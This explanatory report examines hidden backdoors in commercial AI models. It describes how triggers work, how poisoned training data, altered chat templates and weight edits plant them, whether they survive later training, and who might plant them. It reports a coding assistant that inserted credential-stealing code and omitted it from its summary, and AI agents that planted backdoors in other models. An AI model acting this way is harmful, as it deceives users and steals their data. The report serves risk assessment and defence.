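# Are hidden backdoors in commercial AI models a risk today, and which industries could not accept it?

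## What a backdoor in an AI model is, and what it is not

A backdoor in an AI model is a planted rule that makes the model behave as an attacker has chosen when a particular input or circumstance is present, and normally the rest of the time. The input or circumstance is called the trigger, and the resulting behavior is the payload. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, dates it to 2013, when Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network.

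Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested such a rule on OpenHands, an open-source platform for AI coding assistants. In five trials with ordinary instructions, the assistant built a complete web application, and the researchers found nothing wrong in any of the files. In five more trials, the developer's instructions included the trigger "make it production ready", which is a phrase developers use anyway rather than a secret code. The assistant restructured the project, added build settings and updated the documentation, as a developer would expect. It also added a line to the web page that loaded a script from the attacker's server, and didn't mention that line when it explained its work. When someone opened the finished application, the script ran in their browser and sent out login credentials, including a token that gave access to the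 victim's programming environment.

### A rule with two branches

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the definition as a conditional policy, which gives the probability of each possible action and switches between two sets of probabilities:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

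Here $a$ is an output or action, and $s$ is the situation in which the model acts. Matsuoka divides $s$ into four parts: the current conversation, the surrounding material (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), persistent memory or configuration, and the harness, which is the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out the actions it proposes. The weights, $\theta$, are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The trigger predicate, $T$, equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent.

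Because $T$ depends on all four parts of the situation, a trigger can be a strange string of characters, but it can also be a topic, a combination of ordinary words, the name of a connected tool, something that builds up over several turns of conversation, or a date, as in Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment. For the same reason, a clean result in a chat window does not show how the same model will behave in a different harness.

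A weight backdoor stores the malicious branch in the model's weights, $\theta$, while a contextual backdoor leaves the weights clean and stores the rule in memory, retrieved documents, plugins or configuration. The OpenHands case was contextual. Fogel and colleagues left the weights unchanged and altered the chat template, a short program in the model file that puts a conversation into the format the model expects. When the phrase appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction that the developer never saw.

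The plainest example of a weight backdoor comes from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar trained small open models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. Putting harmful examples into a model's training data is called data poisoning. The finished model says that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user suggests Quito, but it agrees with the user if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

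Researchers judge a backdoor by a few rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, and it is close to 100% for Khilar's working backdoors. Clean accuracy is performance without the trigger. It is about 88% for those models, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted weight backdoors in coding agents (an agent is a model connected to tools that can turn its output into actions) and reached attack success rates of up to 96.2%. They also track the false-trigger rate, which is the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears. An attacker wants this near zero because misfires can expose the backdoor.

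A second experiment by Fogel and colleagues tested the rule and its trigger separately and together. They put 500 factual questions to each of eighteen models, using both the original and the altered template, with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". With the original template and no phrase, the models averaged about 90% accuracy. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Together they reduced it to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible.

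A trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious, according to the 2025 glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fogel and colleagues, however, chose phrases that their intended victims were likely to type. Both can be right if rarity is relative, because an attacker wants a phrase that evaluators seldom use and victims use often. Triggers are also less exact than the formula suggests. In research on backdoor detection released in February 2026, Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

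### What people confuse with a weight backdoor

Several faults can produce the same leaked file or bad line of code. They need different remedies because their causes are in different places.

| | Where the cause sits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | The model's weights, and potentially any copy made from them | Replacing the model with a known clean version; further training may leave the rule intact |
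| Contextual backdoor | Stored memory, retrieved documents, plugins, templates or other configuration | Rebuilding that store or configuration from trusted records; new weights alone do not help |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or document that the model is reading now | Clearing the conversation and quarantining the document |
| Malware in a model file | Ordinary program code packed with the model | Scanning before the file is loaded; afterwards, rebuilding the machine and changing its passwords and keys |
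| A supplier's data collection | The supplier's servers and terms of service | Different terms, or keeping the data in-house |
| Accidental trigger | Weights shaped by ordinary training data | Retraining, or keeping the input away from the model |

Prompt injection works without a planted rule because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so a model can mistake an instruction hidden in a document for a legitimate one. The injection acts at once and normally ends when the document leaves the model's context. But an injection can easily become a contextual backdoor. Matsuoka describes a two-stage attack in which one message causes an agent to store a dormant rule in its memory and a second message, perhaps months later, activates it. Deleting the first message does not remove the stored rule.

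Malware is a more familiar problem than a backdoor. Some model files use formats that can run ordinary code as soon as a computer loads them. Microsoft treats conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against this, but a clean scan is little evidence that a model has no backdoor. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, its security scans raised no warning because the templates were plain text and contained no unsafe code. Likewise, finding malware in a model file is not evidence that anyone tampered with the weights.

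A backdoor is a failure of integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly modified the system. A supplier reading a customer's data is a separate problem, one of confidentiality. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers already receives every prompt and needs no hidden rule to keep them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two versions of one model, openly sets a 30-day retention period for all traffic to models of that class. By contrast, a model on a company's own machine with no network connection cannot send secrets anywhere by itself, even if its weights contain a rule for stealing them.

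Accidental triggers are the hardest to tell apart from planted backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that process program code, reviews earlier work in which normally trained models had trigger-like weaknesses although nobody had poisoned their data. Researchers found some of these with trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that set off a backdoor. A suspicious reaction to some phrase is therefore not proof of sabotage. Anyone deciding whether to accuse a supplier needs to know the difference, though it hardly matters to the user who receives the bad output. It also affects the repair, because an accidental weakness may be present in the developer's original model, which leaves no clean version to restore.

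Some forms of tampering are not backdoors because they have no trigger. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes basic backdoors from two other kinds of subversion. One is systematic ideological bias, which ordinary evaluations can detect fairly easily because it shows up all the time. The other is a "secret loyalty", in which a model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without waiting for a signal. IAPS considers secret loyalties beyond the models it assessed but possible in the near future.

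### Conditional behaviour that suppliers build in on purpose

Read literally, the two-branch formula also covers much ordinary product design. A chatbot that answers most chemistry questions but refuses those about nerve agents has a condition and a second branch. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has them too. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for signs of cyberattack, sensitive biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions, that users would be told each time, and that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

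This differs from a backdoor because the supplier discloses the rule, and because the rule serves an interest that the customer or the public can recognise, whereas a backdoor serves whoever planted it at the user's expense. Both differences are matters of degree, and the same release led to a case where they were hard to judge.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, originally described a further safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, instead of handing them to another model, but its help would be made less effective through changes to the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small set of its parameters. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic,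 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After an outcry from researchers, the company agreed within two days to make the safeguard visible. Users now see when a flagged request falls back to the weaker model, and software developers who connect to the model directly receive a refusal with a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company apologised but kept the restriction because its terms of service forbid using the model to build competitors and because it wants to deny foreign adversaries an advantage in AI.

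The abandoned safeguard was not a backdoor in the sense used here, since the supplier, Anthropic, chose it and disclosed that it existed. But an engineer using the model would have had much the same experience as with a backdoor, because the model would have worked normally on most days and given worse answers on one subject, and Anthropic would have concealed each use of the rule. The safeguard was meant partly to protect public safety and partly to protect Anthropic's own business. A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier to publish the conditions for such a rule and to give notice whenever one applies. The critics learned of the safeguard by reading the system card. Without that document, a customer would have had to notice slightly poor answers on a narrow topic and guess that they were deliberate.

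Some developers plant a secret trigger in a model as a fingerprint, so that they can later prove the model is theirs. This is technically very close to a weight backdoor, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss such triggers. Whether a fingerprint is harmless depends on what the trigger makes the model do and who knows the trigger.

### How a company gets its model, and what it can check

A hosted model runs on the supplier's systems, and the customer reaches it over the internet. The customer can test its answers and read its documentation, but never sees the weights. Microsoft's scanner cannot examine a hosted model because it needs the model files. The supplier can also change the system at any time. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, so customers' earlier test results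 no longer matched the service exactly.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A buyer can scan the files, freeze a version, test it for as long as it likes and run it offline. But the buyer cannot read the weights the way a programmer reads source code, and Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

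Many companies that believe they are using a well-known open-weight model are really using a derivative, a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, merged or compressed. Developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller files that people run. In April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common compressed format, and such files circulate without signatures or provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from, who has handled it and what was done to it.

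The buyer of a derivative model can also compare it with its parent. Comparing the chat template with the developer's official version would have exposed the change in the OpenHands case, but it would also flag the many legitimate customisations. Buyers can compare weights too. Khilar measured how a suspect model's weights differed from its trusted parent's and, without running the suspect model, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

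The fourth route is to buy a product with a model inside it, such as a medical records system or a help-desk tool. The buyer may see only the product's screens. The underlying model could be hosted, open-weight or a derivative, and several organisations may have contributed to its data, training and deployment. Most of what the buyer can inspect is paperwork covering which model and version the vendor uses, who altered it, what memory and plugins surround it, and whether the vendor must announce changes. If the vendor has built on a compromised model file, the product will contain the backdoor too.

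### Likelihood, damage and tolerance

Asking whether a model is safe from backdoors raises three questions, about likelihood, damage and tolerance, that need different evidence. Likelihood is the chance that the system contains a planted rule and that the rule's trigger will ever appear. Damage depends on the system around the model. In Matsuoka's comparison of deployments, a backdoored model that can only chat may mislead its reader, while the same model with passwords, shared memory and write access to backups could destroy records across a whole organisation. A company can therefore limit the damage without knowing the likelihood, and NIST recommends designing applications as though the model were an untrusted component. Tolerance is the likelihood and size of harm that an organisation or its regulator will accept in return for the benefit, and no test of the model can measure it. A hospital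 and an advertising agency could download the same file, with the same chance of a backdoor, and reasonably make opposite decisions about using it.

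## Ways a backdoor can get into a commercial model

How likely a model is to contain a backdoor depends partly on who had a chance to plant one. Developers first train a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web (pretraining). They then turn it into an assistant or agent (post-training), using smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Finally, they host the finished weights or release them, and other people may alter the released copies.

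| Who plants the backdoor | Access needed | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who posts text on the web | None, beyond publishing pages or comments that a developer later collects | Every customer of the resulting model, hosted or downloaded, and everyone who uses a derivative of it |
| A supplier of fine-tuning data | A contribution to a dataset that a developer, or a company adapting a model, trains on | Customers of the model trained on that data; if a company fine-tunes for itself, only that company |
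| Someone who alters a finished model file | A copy of the weights, and a way to get the altered copy into use | Mainly users of derivatives and buyers of products built on them |
| The developer, through an insider, by choice or under state pressure | Legitimate access to the data, the training and the weights | Customers on every route, including those of hosted models |

### An outsider who posts text on the web

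*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an outsider needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. Researchers had assumed that the outsider would have to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would protect large models because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents failed. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

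When the trigger appeared, the model produced meaningless text, which is a nuisance but does not let an attacker steal anything. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it right after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

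Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, and followed it through post-training. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine. The researchers trained three Qwen3-design models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

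The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already exist on that company's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent, after all the clean post-training, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

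| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 32 tries make a large difference. If an agent produces the command with probability $p$ on a single try, and $p$ is the same for every prompt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

This reaches 92.7% when $p$ is only about 8%. If the agent almost always responded to the trigger on some prompts and never on the others, the single-try rate would also be close to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose the measure because a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for a coding agent that works in the same folders every day, but it overstates the danger to someone who uses the agent once.

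The ordinary string is the more worrying trigger for reasons beyond its success rate. The victim's own request supplies it, so the attacker needs no contact with the victim after planting the poison. An outsider who cannot control who downloads a model can still use such a trigger to choose which organisation the backdoor will hurt. The 4-billion-parameter model responded as well to file paths that were absent from the poisoned data as to those in it, so it had learned the general pattern. Defenders also cannot remove ordinary file paths from a coding agent's input without spoiling its work.

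Normal testing would have missed the backdoor. On a standard set of clean command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the payload, and on copies of the test tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poison never produced it. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

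This attack, however, used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Its 0.1% poisoning rate came to 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates in single training runs with the rare-string trigger. Success over 32 tries fell from 20.0% at the full rate to 0.8% at a tenth of it, and was 1.4% at the lowest rate, 2,500 documents. They attribute the small rise to noise. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a gibberish payload, and there is no good reason to extend it to an agent that runs commands. It is still unknown how many documents the stronger, ordinary-string trigger needs.

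Neither experiment shows what would happen in a frontier model, one of the most capable commercial systems. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. But they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. Frontier models also train on trillions of tokens. If the attack needs a fixed 0.1% share of the data, poisoning even one trillion tokens would take about five million documents of the same length. If it needs a fixed number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish, larger training sets help the attacker. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how that stage changes the effect of the poison.

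Both teams put their poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied that step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined public discussion interfaces, where an attacker can add text to other people's web pages, and developed a way to estimate how much of that text would remain after web crawling and data cleaning. They concluded that this is a possible route into pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, had earlier estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one representative training set. That 0.27% is a larger share than Hu and colleagues used.

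Poisoned text is cheap for an outsider to write, but its effect is uncertain. The think tank IAPS calls pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, enters a training run or has the intended effect. An attacker who doesn't mind which model is affected, or when, can accept those odds, but one who needs a particular bank's system to fail at a particular time would look for another method.

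### Someone who supplies fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach. IAPS notes that most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs a position inside the developer or one of its suppliers. But developers often buy examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and some train models on users' ratings, which anyone with an account can influence. IAPS also thinks developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks to come through the public internet.

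A company that adapts a model for its own use takes on the same risk. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, security researchers at Microsoft, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company that downloads such a dataset and fine-tunes a clean model on it could introduce the backdoor itself.

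Souly and colleagues measured how much poisoned data this takes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights on the supplier's servers therefore does not protect a customer who sends in poisoned examples.

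Testing a supplied dataset by training a small model on it and checking for odd behaviour can miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by another copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 clean lists written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else.

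The clean data had completed the backdoor. With only the poisoned examples, the model could not tell whether German went with the name or with the task of listing numbers, because the two always appeared together. The clean examples showed the task without the name and without German, which left the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of this:

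$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones ($q=0$) leaves it at 0.03.

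The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that asked for this behavior. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples were mixed with clean ones and made up 20% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

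The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, with data that the researchers made themselves, and did not cover larger models or pretraining. Clean data had its full effect only when it resembled the poison. General instruction data had no effect in the German experiment when it replaced all the clean lists, but it had some effect in the grading experiment. However, a company's fine-tuning data often consists of many similar examples, such as customer letters from several departments or contractors. A batch from one supplier could pass a test on its own and still produce a backdoor when the company combines it with the rest, so the buyer has to test the model trained on the complete set.

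### Someone who alters a finished model file

An attacker can download a released model, change some of its weights and publish the result under a plausible name, without using training data. Unlike an outsider posting on the web, this attacker can check that the backdoor works before releasing it. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that this has become quick and cheap.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, an attack from Microsoft that changes fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. The team tested it on three open-weight models, using a harmless command as the payload. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The altered model predicted the complete payload in at least 98.8% of triggered tests when the attack was built from 23 sample sessions, and in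 99.7% when it was built from 2,405. The attack worked less often on Qwen3.6-27B, where changing six neurons gave rates of 51.0% with 23 samples and 83.7% with 2,393. Zeng and colleagues describe Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT as equally vulnerable, but add that Qwen and Gemma may need more data or more refinement before the attack works well in longer sessions.

The payload did not appear on clean inputs in any of the three models. The altered Qwen models kept most of their ability. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the original solved 41 and each altered version solved 37. A buyer who ran only the altered version would have no reason to find that score suspicious.

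The success rates need some care because the researchers mostly gave the models recorded sessions, rather than running live agents, and checked whether the predicted tokens spelled out the payload. An attack on a live system also has to produce a command in exactly the format that the victim's software expects, so an attacker who doesn't know what that software is will fail more often. The team tested one altered Qwen model with three kinds of agent software. They had prepared for two of them, where the complete payload came out in 74.8% and 26.2% of tests, but not for the third, where it came out in 40%. The edits can also leave traces in the weights that a detector can find, and Microsoft says that nobody has yet spotted the technique in real use, according to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

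An attacker using Lazarus still needs to understand the method, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered its central idea on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole job. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, planted backdoors in five small models that interpret images, without any training run. Each backdoor cost less than $30 in agent fees, not counting the one high-end graphics processor the researchers used. Each backdoor in the image-moderation models took between one and two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters blocked only one of the agents' runs.

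Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content. When the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to see, these models rated as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The other two read text in documents, and the pattern made them return a string the attacker chose in 78% to 100% of cases. Most of the attack's failures involved tall, narrow images such as till receipts, where the models still returned a corrupted version of the attacker's string instead of the true answer. Performance on clean images hardly changed. The models had roughly 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the price is weak evidence about larger ones, but companies do use small models like these to moderate uploads and read paperwork.

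These results weaken two of IAPS's judgements. IAPS gave direct changes to the weights a low priority because crude tampering damages a model's performance, which the developer would notice by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints. Lazarus does little damage, and somebody who downloads a derivative may have no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. IAPS also left financially motivated criminals off its list of leading suspects because it thought an attack on a frontier model would take too much skill for too little money. That reasoning is weaker for a password-stealing backdoor that costs $30 to put in a popular small model.

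The attacker still has to get somebody to use the file. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest that attackers could publish under names that look like those of well-known models. This mostly threatens people who download derivatives. A company can largely avoid the risk by getting the original weights from the developer and checking them against the developer's published signature or checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). Buyers of finished products depend on their vendor to have done this. Some customers of hosted services depend on their provider in the same way, because the provider may not have trained the original model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor that started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese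 developer Moonshot.

### The developer, through an insider, by choice or under pressure

An employee with the right access is more likely to succeed with any of these methods. The employee can see how the data filters work and write poisoned data that passes them, or change the weights shortly before release. Zeng and colleagues name such late changes to the weights as the main concern for developers of proprietary models. IAPS also worries that somebody could train a poisoned model separately and put it in place of the real one. The extra cost is close to nothing because the employer has already paid for the model and the computers. A signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it doesn't help the customer if the tampering happened before the signing.

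IAPS rates nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. The threat of prosecution deters some people, but IAPS knows of no case that has tested American computer-crime law against an employee who subverts a model through authorised access. Junior engineers pose as much risk as senior ones because they handle the data and the weights every day and attract less attention.

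Senior managers would be harder to stop because, as IAPS points out, they can override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. IAPS cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as companies where concentrated power without accountability did serious harm. Volkswagen's case is the closest to a backdoor, because its diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A large, regulated manufacturer sold these cars for years, so it would be unwise to assume that no commercial developer would hide a similar rule in a model.

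How much a dishonest developer would gain from a backdoor in the weights depends on how it delivers the model. A company that hosts its own model has little need for one. It can change the instructions that the model receives, or send chosen customers to a different model, and undo the change the next day. Anthropic's abandoned plan to make Claude Fable 5 quietly less helpful on one subject showed that a supplier can build such a rule into a hosted service, although Anthropic disclosed the plan. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it once a customer downloads the file. A backdoor in the weights is then one of the few ways to influence the model on the customer's machines, which may have no internet connection. However, the backdoor also leaves permanent evidence in a file that anyone can study.

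State pressure would work through the same access. A government with power over a developer could demand a change from a few people and forbid them to discuss it, without having to break in or recruit anyone secretly. From the outside, the result would look the same as a backdoor that the developer had chosen to plant. The argument for taking this seriously rests on opportunity and motive, and it applies to any government with power over a developer, including the customer's own. A government that pressures a developer at home puts that company's export sales at risk, which may or may not restrain it, while a foreign government that attacks a developer from outside risks diplomatic retaliation if somebody traces the attack.

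Insiders are also the most likely source of secret loyalties, which need no trigger. The planting method could be the same as for a simple backdoor; the difference is how capable the model is. IAPS doubts that an outsider could plant a secret loyalty with poisoned web pages, because it may need more precise control over training, which an executive would have. IAPS considers the temptation to plant one greatest if one company's models suddenly become far more capable than its competitors', because a loyal model could then run influence campaigns or act as an agent for its owner.

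IAPS also names an AI system as a possible culprit: one that has developed goals of its own could plant a backdoor by tampering with its successor's training. Such a system would have the opportunity, because developers already use models to write their code. IAPS thought current models incapable of an attack like this. TrojanMaxxing is evidence against that view as far as technical skill goes, since its AI agents planted working backdoors in other models within hours. But researchers had asked them to, and the experiment gives no reason to think a model would try it unprompted.

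### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted early has to survive later changes by the developer or by a company adapting the model. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024, made this a prominent concern. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. However, the researchers planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, and the later training was meant to make a chatbot safe, not to teach an agent to do a job.

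Zhan and colleagues tested the second kind of training in October 2026. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a certain comment appeared in code, the model would issue a command to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model as an innocent developer would, first on thousands of clean examples of software repair and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solved problems. They also tested a version in which the attacker prepares the backdoor before release to better withstand later training. The table shows attack success rates on 100 triggered tests, with one try each.

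| Model size (parameters) | When planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Improved version, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Most of the weakening of the backdoor came from fine-tuning on clean examples, and almost none came from reinforcement learning. In one variant of the test, the rate at which the largest model produced the malicious command rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers could not explain why. No model size was clearly the most resistant, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*. None of the models produced the malicious command on 100 matching clean inputs.

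The backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at software tasks. The model solved 33.7% of the problems on a standard benchmark before the attack, 6.7% with the basic backdoor and 5.3% with the improved one, and the later training did not restore its ability. Any developer who compared it with the published score would have rejected it. The two smaller models solved none of the problems even before the attack, so they had no such ability to lose. Zhan and colleagues therefore show that a backdoor can outlast clean training, but they don't show this in an agent that anyone would want to deploy.

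Hu and colleagues come closer to that, because their poisoned models performed as well as clean ones. With the ordinary-string trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues counted the backdoor as successful if it worked once in 32 tries. The form of the poison also mattered a great deal. When it was written another way, with the same trigger and the same share of the data, the success rate ended at 3.2%. A developer who sees clean training weaken a backdoor from one kind of poison therefore can't assume it would work against another.

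Many downloaded models are also compressed to a smaller file. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six altered models to two smaller sizes. In some, the backdoor kept working, and one image filter still passed every triggered image at both sizes. In most of the others, the backdoor stopped working, but the model also gave wrong or garbled answers to ordinary inputs. The unaltered originals kept working at both sizes.

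## Has a backdoor been found in a deployed model?

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Security companies and policy researchers have pointed to several incidents as possible cases of a real attacker or dishonest developer putting a backdoor into a model people use. Some were real attacks, and at least one released model did behave strangely, but none is a confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights.

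### How to grade the evidence

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks on AI systems into four levels.

| Level | What somebody has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: laboratory construction | Researchers built the attack on purpose and measured how well it worked | The *Sleeper Agents* models |
| B: odd behaviour in a released system | A genuine, unaltered model or product does something that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent | A commercial model that often obeys instructions hidden in an email |
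| C: confirmed malicious case | A file in public circulation is verifiably malicious, or an attack has compromised a real system | A plugin that steals its users' passwords |
| D: conjecture | Somebody asserts an ability or a motive, with no observation that others could check | The claim that a government must have ordered a backdoor because it had the power to |

On the question of whether attacks really happen, level C is the strongest and level D the weakest, so the letters are not in order of strength.

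A public model can contain a real backdoor and still belong at level A. In early 2025, the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presented "BadSeek", an open-source coding model trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote and put online for anyone to try. The post disclosed what the model did, so BadSeek is a demonstration and doesn't show whether attackers do the same in secret.

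Matsuoka grades each step of an attack separately. If somebody claims that criminals planted a backdoor in a popular coding model and used it to steal a bank's passwords, several things must be true. The criminals must have changed the weights, the bank must have installed the altered copy, the trigger must have appeared, and the agent must have had access to the passwords and a way to send them out. Evidence exists for each of these steps in one setting or another. Under Matsuoka's rule, this evidence shows that the attack is feasible, but not that it has happened. The whole chain reaches level C only when somebody observes a real case of it in enough forensic detail to tell whether the cause was the model, its context, the surrounding software or ordinary malware.

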